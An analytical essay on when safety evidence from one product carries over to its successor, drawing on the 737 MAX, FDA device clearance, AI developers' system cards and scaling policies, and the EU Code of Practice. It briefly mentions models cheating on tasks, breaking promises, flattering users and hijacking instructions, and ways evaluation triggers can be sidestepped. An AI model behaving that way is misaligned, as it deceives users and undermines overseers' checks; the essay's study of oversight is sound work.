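A second mistake, which is harder to spot, is to review only the parts a change affects and leave out the parts it depends on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined why certification had not caught the interaction between MCAS and the sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had not changed the sensor from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review. But the sensor had become critical to safety because MCAS depended on it. The experts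 recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

The invoice company's equivalent of the sensor is its email inbox. Fraudsters have always posed as suppliers and emailed to ask for payment to a new account. When A was in use, the worst such a message could do was mislead a clerk. B can act on it by editing the bank details itself. The inbox hasn't changed, so people reviewing what changed between A and B might never consider it.

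The crashes happened even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. It found that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how people would interact with them. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, also found that both had followed the established process, and that the limitations of that process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

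The day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS forced down the nose of the same aircraft on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew which switches would stop it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts that the captain reported warnings in the maintenance log but left out the switches, so the log lacked the fact the next crew most needed.

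The Changed Product Rule depends on separating what has changed from what hasn't. An AI developer can do this after adding a tool or replacing a filter without changing the model, but not after retraining the model, because training can alter billions of weights at once and any part of the model's behaviour could change. For a new model, it is sensible to assume, as the experts recommended for aircraft, that a change affects the whole system until someone shows otherwise.

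### Chains of equivalence

The FDA cleared the Therac-25 through the 510(k) route, named after the section of the law that created it. The manufacturer has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. The manufacturer often doesn't need a clinical trial. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that about 98% of the devices that require review before sale take this route.

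The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress first required such reviews. Small differences can accumulate along the chain. If each device failed 10% more often than the one before, the difference at any one step would be very hard to detect, but after ten steps the newest device would fail 2.6 times as often as the first (1.1¹⁰).

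The best-known example is an artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The metal surfaces could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, when data from a British registry suggested that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the earlier devices on which its clearance rested, and found 95 of them spanning more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. A new device could therefore count as formally equivalent to an older one that doctors had long since learned to avoid.

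A manufacturer could also cite one predicate for the cup and another for the ball, even though no earlier device had combined them in the same way. Developers of AI systems can make the same error if they combine a model and a set of tools that each have a good record, and assume that both records apply to the combination.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a requirement in French railway law that a changed system be "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as safe as it was before the change. This requirement concerns safety itself, whereas 510(k) review mainly concerns whether two devices are alike. If engineers could measure safety perfectly, a series of such changes could never make a system less safe. In practice they can't, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how accurately they measure safety.

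The French rule would have required AECL to compare the whole Therac-25 with its predecessor, including the missing interlocks. But "globally" also allows a gain in one place to make up for a loss in another. Someone would have to decide how many small errors are as bad as one disaster, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the new risk.

Chains of comparisons grow much faster for AI models than for hip implants. A developer that releases a model every six weeks and compares each one with the last could reach the tenth generation in just over a year. But a developer can also keep the original model and test the newest one directly against it on the same tasks, which no hip manufacturer could do with patients. This would show how much the models had changed over the whole chain, at least on the tasks tested.

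### The case for approving products by comparison

Accidents are a biased sample of derived products, because nobody investigates the ones that work. SCC (2020), the report of a special committee on aircraft certification that advised the US Transportation Department, defends amended certificates. It argues that a new type isn't safer just because regulators examined all of it, and that a derivative benefits from the proven record of the design it is based on. Allowing changes to existing types also encourages manufacturers to make safety improvements that might otherwise wait for a new aircraft. But the report warns that after many adaptations, old assumptions may no longer fit and may need specific validation.

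Delaying a better product can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new radiotherapy machine would save ten more patients a month than the old one, and a full review takes six months. Sixty patients would die because of the delay. Suppose also that a hidden fault would kill 300 people before anyone withdrew the machine, and that the review were certain to find it. The review would then save more lives on average than the delay lost only if the chance of such a fault were above 20%. A one-month review of the most important changes would lead to only ten deaths, so it would be worthwhile above about 3%, provided it were just as certain to find the fault. That is hard to ensure, because the narrower reviews of the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX covered the wrong things.

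In its introductory letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Many of those flights were on derivative aircraft, so approving aircraft by their predecessors can't be generally reckless. But the figure doesn't separate derivatives from new types, so it can't show which are safer.

Recalls of medical devices offer a more direct test. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had come through 510(k) and 21 through full premarket approval, and most of the rest were exempt from review. If about 98% of reviewed devices go through 510(k), as Shapiro reports, their rate of serious recalls would be about one-thirteenth of the rate for fully reviewed devices, though critics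 of 510(k) often cite the 80 recalls as evidence against it.

The FDA reserves full approval mainly for the riskiest products, such as heart valves and pacemakers, so these figures don't show that full approval makes devices more dangerous. They do support the modest claim that most devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones never have a serious recall.

Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that, among devices cleared through 510(k), those whose predicates had the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have one themselves. Some of that difference may be because some kinds of device are riskier than others. Still, it suggests that a predecessor's record helps predict its successor's safety, and that regulators should use bad records as well as good ones. Yet a device can remain a valid predicate even after its manufacturer has recalled it. An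 AI developer would make the same mistake if it kept citing an earlier model as its safe baseline after finding a serious fault in that model.

Developers can often withdraw an AI model quickly, which changes the balance between delay and risk. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while replacing a faulty hip implant takes an operation for each patient. Quick withdrawal makes a lighter review more reasonable for faults that appear early and do limited damage, such as flattery. It cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a leaked database or a payment that a fraudster has withdrawn, and a model can reach millions of people before anyone notices a fault.

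### Updates that regulators approve in advance

Medical AI, such as a program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, may improve each time its maker retrains it, but a new 510(k) submission for every significant update would be slow and expensive. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which specify in advance what updates a maker may release without another submission. The FDA database now shows whether each device has one.

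According to FDA guidance, a plan for an AI device should contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the program on images from a new scanner;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how users will learn of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and of how the protocol will control the risks.

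Suppose the stroke program's plan requires each retrained version to find at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than the approved version and no drop in performance for any age group. A version that finds 96% but does worse for patients over 75 fails, even though its average has improved. The maker can't drop the age requirement after seeing the result without going back to the FDA. Because the test is set in advance, the maker is much less tempted to explain away a bad result.

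The rules also limit the growth of chains. If another manufacturer uses the stroke program as a predicate, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under the plan. Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal for update notices similarly compares every version with the original.

Anthropic's scope-of-applicability clause for Claude Opus 4 resembles a change control plan, but Anthropic wrote the conditions and decided for itself whether Opus 4.1 met them. The FDA, by contrast, must approve a change control plan before the maker can use it.

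The method suits products with a narrow purpose and an agreed way to measure success. A stroke program has one task, and doctors can eventually find out whether each patient had a stroke. A general AI model writes code, gives medical information and operates other software, and a new generation may gain abilities that the developer did not foresee. The plan would then have no pass mark for the dangers those abilities might bring. Such plans are more promising for limited updates to general models, such as retuning a filter or training the model a little further, than for new generations.

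The invoice company and its supplier could agree on a plan of this kind for Model A. The plan might let the supplier retrain A on new invoice layouts, as long as every version caught a set of planted errors and still left each payment for a clerk to approve. It would not cover replacing A with B, because B would no longer leave payments for a clerk to approve.

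## What safety evidence do AI developers carry over between releases?

Unlike makers of medical devices, AI developers mostly write their own rules for retesting a new model and can change those rules. Their documents show fairly well which tests they repeat but not which ones they skip, because people seldom report tests they didn't run.

It helps to separate the things a developer might reuse. Suppose Model A's supplier once gave it 1,000 invoices with planted errors. A caught 970 of the errors, and the supplier concluded that A was safe enough to prepare payments. For Model B, the supplier could reuse:

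- the test, by giving B the same 1,000 invoices;
- the result, by assuming that B would also catch about 970 errors;
- the conclusion, by treating B as safe enough until someone finds a reason not to.

Rerunning an earlier model's test on its successor gives the developer new evidence about the successor, but only about the faults the test's designers had in mind. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on the company's usual tests, none of which measured flattery.

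Reusing an earlier model's result for its successor gives no new evidence, so the reused result is only as good as the reasons for thinking the two models are alike. Reuse also carries over any mistake in the original. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Anyone who had applied the wrong figure to a later model would have had to correct the figure there too.

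The supplier carries over the most when it reuses its conclusion that A was safe enough, because that conclusion also depended on the clerks who approved payments, on A's narrow permissions and on what the supplier meant by "safe enough".

### What developers repeat and what they infer

Anthropic's choices are the easiest to follow because its system cards are so long. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200 pages, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has about 40. The table shows how Anthropic treated different kinds of evidence for some of its 2026 models.

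| Model and evidence | What the developer did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment | Anthropic ran them on the new model | Its scaling policy |
| Claude Sonnet 5: tests of overall risk in several areas | Anthropic ran them, although it already had more capable models | Its scaling policy |
| Claude Fable 5: level of misaligned behaviour | Anthropic inferred it from Mythos 5 | The underlying model is the same |
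| Claude Opus 5: alignment risk | Anthropic ran new tests, but based its rating partly on Fable 5's | Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties |
| Models that do not push the frontier: trials with human participants | Anthropic says it may omit them | The results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment |

Anthropic mostly reruns the same tests on new models instead of relying on earlier results. It did this even for Claude Opus 4.1, a minor version released under an earlier policy. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for that model covers harmful and harmless requests, child safety, bias, hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, alignment and cheating on tasks, as well as the evaluations in Anthropic's scaling policy. OpenAI left a much larger gap in its published evidence when it released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card.

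Conclusions from new tests can still depend on an older model. Anthropic concluded from its tests of Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable existing model. The tests are good evidence about Opus 4.8's abilities, but concluding that it is no more dangerous requires assuming that people will use the two models in similar conditions. Suppose 1,000 vetted researchers use a strong model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm with it. If ten million members of the public use a weaker model, each with half that chance, the expected harm is 5,000 times as great.

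A developer can also carry over safeguards. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. A filter that worked well on the old model's answers may miss something in the new model's, especially if the new model can explain a dangerous procedure in ways the old one couldn't. Even an unchanged filter therefore needs testing with the new model.

Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise that allows a direct comparison with an earlier model. Teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new its ideas were.

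Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say what number would have crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons. The estimate rose by nearly 80% between the two models. If it rose by as much again for each of the next two models, it would reach about 48 days, and nobody could tell from the published criteria whether that was too high. Repeating a test shows that the risk has grown, but without a numerical limit the developer can reach the same conclusion each time.

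### From a fourfold rule to a judgement

Anthropic used to have a numerical rule for when to repeat its full assessment. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set the interval at three months. In October 2024 the company changed the trigger to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training.

Anthropic made the change because frequent testing had made the tests worse. Its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026) describes a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month deadline. The delay gave staff time to improve their elicitation, meaning the prompts and techniques that testers use to get a model's best performance. Some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that fails a badly run test may look safer than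 it is, so a thorough test every six months can be more useful than a rushed one every three.

However, the same facts could support hiring more testers instead of testing less often. A longer interval also leaves more time for a model to change before anyone examines it fully.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer has a compute rule. Anthropic now commits to:

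- a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones, but not tied to any release;
- a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
- a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed in public.

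Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, if it can justify the grouping. The misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers all the other models in about a page. This saves a lot of work if the others are weaker and similar, but a reader who wants to know about one of them has to accept that Anthropic chose the right model to represent it.

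The new rule has some advantages. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, since a developer can improve a model a lot with better training data or tools. Regular reports also cover changes unrelated to a new model. Anthropic has to describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report and review whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable.

However, the policy doesn't define "significantly more capable", so Anthropic decides what counts. In its earlier report on Opus 4, Anthropic had set a more precise limit of three months' progress in reasoning.

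The baseline for comparison also changes with each release. Suppose Anthropic released a model every six weeks, each with 50% more effective compute than the last. After four releases, effective compute would have grown about fivefold (1.5⁴), so the old rule would have required a full assessment. Under the new rule, Anthropic would not need a separate analysis if it had discussed each model's risks in its system card and judged none significantly more capable than the last. The six-month limit on risk reports stops this from continuing indefinitely. In practice, Anthropic has published much more testing than this minimum.

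Outsiders have little power over these judgements. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The policy requires an external review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that readers need. Anthropic has gone further by inviting METR to review several of its reports.

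An earlier Anthropic commitment was a better response to uncertainty. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate research, and the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold for automating research. This extra work is sensible when a developer can't show that a successor is below a danger level.

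Small differences in wording affected what the promise covered. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 first described the promise as applying to "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5, but Anthropic later corrected this to "all future frontier models" to match the original. A cheaper model that exceeded Opus 4.5 but fell short of Anthropic's best model might need a report under the first wording but not the second.

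### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies also began with numerical thresholds for new evaluations. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A fourfold increase would therefore have triggered tests at OpenAI and Anthropic but not necessarily at Google DeepMind. These differences suggest that none of the thresholds had a strong scientific basis.

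Google DeepMind and OpenAI later came to rely more on judgement to decide when to evaluate models, as Anthropic did. By February 2025, Google DeepMind planned to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

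OpenAI's second category is valuable because it covers changes outside the model. The supplier of the invoice software would have to reassess Model A if it let A release payments, even if A's weights stayed the same. The third category is hard to apply in practice, because the developer can discover an unexpectedly large gain only by testing the update. The rule therefore works only if OpenAI runs at least a quick set of tests on every update, including those it expects to be minor.

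Developers' model cards often report results as changes from the previous model. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in refusal rates and safety scores from Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 on cybersecurity, dangerous weapons and child safety. This saves readers from comparing two documents, but they also need the original scores, because a drop in a safety score from 99% to 97% triples the failure rate, while a drop from 60% to 58% raises it by only a twentieth.

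Some cards contain too little for readers to judge whether the developer relied on earlier models' results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" and more of a formality than Anthropic's, though he still found useful information in it. He thought GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose big new risks and was similar in alignment to earlier models. A short card may be enough for such a model, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran few tests, which would mean it had relied on earlier results, or ran many and reported few.

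### When the threshold changes between models

Two successive models can both be "below the threshold" even if the developer moved the threshold between their releases. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and published the card for Opus 4.8 two days later. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old test was whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, and the new test is whether it can replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists.

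Anthropic says the revision better matches the danger the company is worried about. Mowshowitz replies that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, and that it rests on the assumption that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card.

Suppose a developer scores danger from 0 to 100 and raises its threshold from 60 to 80. The old model scored 55 and the new one scores 70. The developer can truthfully report that both are below the threshold, although the new model would have exceeded the old one. To avoid misleading anyone, it could judge both models by both thresholds for at least one release. Anthropic took a step towards this in its August risk report by listing the changes to its thresholds since the previous report.

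Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress at least doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, it specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

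Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, one of the November models, had not crossed the threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But Anthropic defines the threshold by comparing the current pace of progress with its past pace, which METR's figure doesn't directly measure. If progress has become harder over time, it could be only slightly faster than before, even with a large contribution from AI. The dispute is therefore partly about which measure to use, and rerunning the same tests would not settle it.

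### Which version did the developer test?

During training, developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. They can start a slow study on a checkpoint and have the results by the time the final model is ready. The reused results then come from an unfinished version of the same model rather than an earlier release.

How much a checkpoint's results prove about later versions depends on what the developer changes afterwards. Højmark and colleagues found large differences in promise-breaking between early and late versions of o3 from the same training run, so a few more weeks of training may change a model's behavior substantially.

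Even the final card may not make clear which version of the model a score came from. Anthropic states in its card for Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final, released version. But Abraham and Bucknall found that some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest achieved by any of several internal versions, including some with safeguards removed.

Reporting the highest score makes sense for ruling out a danger. If three versions score 40, 55 and 48, and 55 is well below the level of concern, the released version is probably below it too. Testing without safeguards also helps, because it shows what someone might get from the model by defeating them. But the highest score is a poor basis for comparing two generations, because it tends to rise with the number of versions tested. If a model's versions differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of five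 will typically score about 4.7 points above their average. A developer that tested five versions of the old model and one of the new would therefore probably find the new model less capable, even if the two were equally capable.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by running the long study on a checkpoint and then a shorter test on both the checkpoint and the final model. The shorter test needs enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. If each version gets about half of 100 separate tasks right, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces it further.

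McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting such details. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and it covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, it asks developers to report:

- the exact version or versions of the model they tested;
- which safeguards were active, and how testers adapted their methods to them;
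- representative scores, such as the average and the highest, with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty;
- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

The first three would show whether a developer had tested the released model, an earlier checkpoint or a version without safeguards. The fourth would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2. The fifth matters because a test that finishes the night before a launch has little chance of delaying it.

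STREAM also addresses the less obvious problem that a reused test may have changed. For its o3 model, OpenAI took a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols and made them open-ended, so that they would be harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but nobody could compare o3's score with an older model's score on the original questions.

The grader can also change between releases. Developers often use an AI model to mark open-ended answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more generously. Replacing the grader may raise or lower a new model's score even if its answers are no better or worse. In both cases, the developer can correct for the change by running the predecessor again on the new version of the test, which takes little work if the developer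 has kept the old model.

The standard applies only to reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still test an old checkpoint, as long as it said so. Some details could help people build weapons, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these to an independent body and publish a statement from it. This option makes secrecy a weaker reason for telling readers nothing.

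### Can outsiders check?

Abraham and Bucknall studied how well the public can follow changes to a model after its release. They used 29 questions to score nine companies that offer their own models, on topics such as version names, notice before a model is withdrawn, and safety evaluations. The companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. The table shows each company's share of the points available to it, and how many of the seven questions about safety evaluations it met.

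| Company | Share of all points | Safety evaluation questions met |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 62.9% | 3 of 7 |
| OpenAI | 62.2% | 4 of 7 |
| Anthropic | 54.1% | 5 of 7 |
| Google | 48.6% | 4 of 7 |
| xAI | 40.5% | 4 of 7 |
| Mistral | 40.5% | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek | 40.5% | 0 of 7 |
| AI21 | 34.3% | 2 of 7 |
| Meta | 21.6% | 4 of 7 |

A company's overall score is a poor guide to how carefully it retests its models. Meta came last overall but did as well as OpenAI on the safety questions, which gave Meta half of its points. Mistral and DeepSeek earned no points on those questions.

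Six of the nine companies publish safety comparisons between versions, and six show that they repeat safety evaluations for major releases. But none lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect these names to the dated versions customers can request, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Only Anthropic got credit for naming a fixed version that it had evaluated, and the credit was partial because some scores came from several internal versions.

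One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. Abraham and Bucknall also looked only at public information, and they stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A company with a low score may retest its models thoroughly in private.

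A developer's safety test results may not hold for a model bought through another company, because the filters could be different. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Customers could also be using a model that its developer no longer serves directly. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service.

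Customers could run their own tests, but the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict this or plausibly could. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which might also cover some kinds of testing. So a customer who doubts that a successor is as safe as its predecessor may risk losing its account by publishing a comparison.

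Better verification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A tester can record the code and later check that the service still offers the same version. This would be harder to do with a secret model, because outsiders would still have to trust the developer to report the right code for the model that answered. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should lead to disclosure or new tests.

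### How good are the reasons for reuse?

Developers' best argument for skipping a test is that its result wouldn't change anything. Let *q* be the chance that the result would change a decision, *H* the harm that the change would prevent and *K* the cost of the test. The test is worth running when

*q* × *H* > *K*.

Suppose a trial with human participants costs $500,000, and a changed decision would prevent $1 billion of harm. The trial is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-2,000 chance of changing the decision. So when the possible harm is very large, developers can't justify skipping an expensive test just because it is "unlikely to change the assessment." They have a much better reason if cheaper tests have already shown that the new model is weaker than one that went through the full trial.

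The harder problem is that the developer estimates *q* mostly from its experience with earlier models. If it never runs the trials it expects to be uninformative, it can't learn how often they would have surprised it. It could find out by running the full set of studies on a few minor releases chosen at random. If it did this for one release in five, a developer with twenty minor releases would have about four chances to discover that its expectations were wrong, with a fifth of the work of testing them all.

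Critics also object that developers decide which tests are unnecessary and save time and money by skipping them. This doesn't make their decisions wrong, and Anthropic's complaint about rushed testing was reasonable, but it is a good reason for developers to publish which tests they skipped. The invoice company could ask its supplier for a list of the safety claims about Model B, showing which version was tested for each claim, when, and with what permissions. If the entry for changing bank details names Model A, or no model, the company will know to ask for that test first.

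## Which changes should trigger a fresh examination?

A developer that decides case by case how thoroughly to test each successor will often decide close to a launch date, when it is most tempted to test less. It can avoid this by setting re-examination triggers in advance. These are changes or events that require it to test a model afresh. Good triggers cover the changes that make a predecessor's record a poor guide to its successor, without requiring a full review of every trivial update.

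### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the most explicit public rule, in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

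The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Before releasing such a model, a developer normally has to identify these risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. It can do less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

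- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

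The successor has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The successor scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on relevant quick tests. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, permissions or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and the developer has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

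The developer judges each risk separately, so a model could count as similarly safe for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. The table shows which duties no longer apply when a model counts as similarly safe for a risk.

| Duty that falls away | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|
| Having independent outside evaluators test the model | Test the model itself |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | Monitor the model and report serious incidents |
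| Updating the report at least every six months, if the model is similarly safe for every risk identified | Update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold |
| Publishing a summary of the report | Send the AI Office the report, including the reasons for the comparison |

All four duties would let someone outside the company check its work. So if a developer wrongly judges two models to be alike, most of the outsiders who might notice the mistake don't get to check, although the AI Office still receives the developer's reasoning.

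METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets the rule a little more permissively. It would also let developers run lighter evaluations that only confirm the successor is still within established bounds. Appendix 2 does mention "reduced" parts of the assessment but doesn't list them, and METR warns that its template may not fully adhere to the Code.

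If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident reveals a serious fault, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. A developer that releases a model every six weeks could release four more in that time. It still can't keep selling a model it knows is dangerous during those six months, because a separate rule requires it to restrict or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks.

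Model B would fail all three conditions for successors if the invoice company applied them to fraud. It is more capable, has wider permissions, and can change bank details, which creates a new way to lose money. The rule excludes any successor that is noticeably more capable in a relevant way, so it is more useful for a developer's smaller, cheaper models than for its new flagships.

The quick tests are more precise when they contain more questions. With 200 questions and scores of about 60%, two equally able models could easily score nearly 10 percentage points apart. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 questions. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin for measurement error, so a developer should count this uncertainty against the successor.

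The developer should also run both models under the same conditions instead of relying on published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt format. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. A successor could therefore appear to match its reference only because someone ran the test differently.

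### What each trigger catches and misses

Each kind of trigger flags when one of the assumptions that make a predecessor's record "projectible" to its successor, in Reynolds's term, may no longer hold. For triggers based on compute or capability, the assumption is that the successor can do roughly what its predecessor could. Compute is convenient because a developer knows it before training ends, and METR suggests a quick round of tests at each doubling of effective compute. But a compute trigger misses gains from better tools or from more time to work on each answer. A developer could also avoid the tests by stopping at 1.9 times the earlier amount or by leaving later fine-tuning out of the count.

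A trigger based on measured capability can catch gains from any source, but only after someone has run the tests. A developer could avoid setting it off by testing carelessly, or by using a test on which the old and new models both score close to the maximum.

A new training method makes it less safe to assume that a successor has its predecessor's tendencies. But examining only models trained with new methods would have missed the change in the o3 experiment, where the later version had only received more of the same training. Developers can also describe a new method as a refinement of the old one. METR's template avoids arguments over what counts as new by suggesting quick tests after every phase of post-training, whatever the method.

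New tools and permissions change what a model has the opportunity to do. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately makes a material change of this kind must complete a new assessment before releasing it. A rule about permissions doesn't cover changes in the model's surroundings, such as fraudsters learning to write better emails to Model B. A supplier could also split a large change into small ones, by letting B read bank details in March, draft changes to them in May and save the changes in July. The company can prevent this by counting every permission added since the last full examination.

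Behavioural drift is a change in how a model answers while its name stays the same. Monitoring for it is a way to check whether customers are still using the model that the developer evaluated. This works well for common changes but poorly for rare ones. If an update makes a model leak confidential data once in 10,000 answers, a check with 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no leaks. Harmless changes in style may trigger repeated alerts. A developer that knows the prompts could also keep the model's answers to them steady while its other answers change.

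An incident can show that an earlier judgement of a model was wrong. The Code treats serious incidents and near misses as grounds for a new assessment, including those involving a similar model. Near misses matter because a wrong payment that a clerk happens to stop wouldn't otherwise count against A. But this trigger works only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, so it can't prevent the first disaster. A developer could also define incidents narrowly, or not look for them.

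Failed predictions can give an earlier warning. The Code requires developers to list foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and to reassess the model if one occurs. A developer could go further and predict test scores. Suppose it expects a successor to complete between 30% and 36% of a set of hacking tasks, but the model completes 48%. Even if the threshold for danger is 70%, the developer has misunderstood how its training changes its models, and should find out why the prediction failed before relying on its other expectations.

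A developer could avoid failed predictions by making its predictions very vague. Outsiders can check for this if the developer states how confident it is. If it gives 90% ranges and its first 30 results all fall inside them, the ranges are probably too wide, because accurate ranges would contain all 30 results only about 4% of the time.

Reviews at fixed intervals protect against changes outside the model, such as attackers finding new ways around filters or testers learning to draw more capability from the same weights. The Code partly defeats this purpose by not requiring its six-monthly update if the model is unchanged, though developers must still reassess a model if better test methods undermine their earlier results. A developer could also release a major update the day after a review, and under a fixed schedule it wouldn't be examined until the next one.

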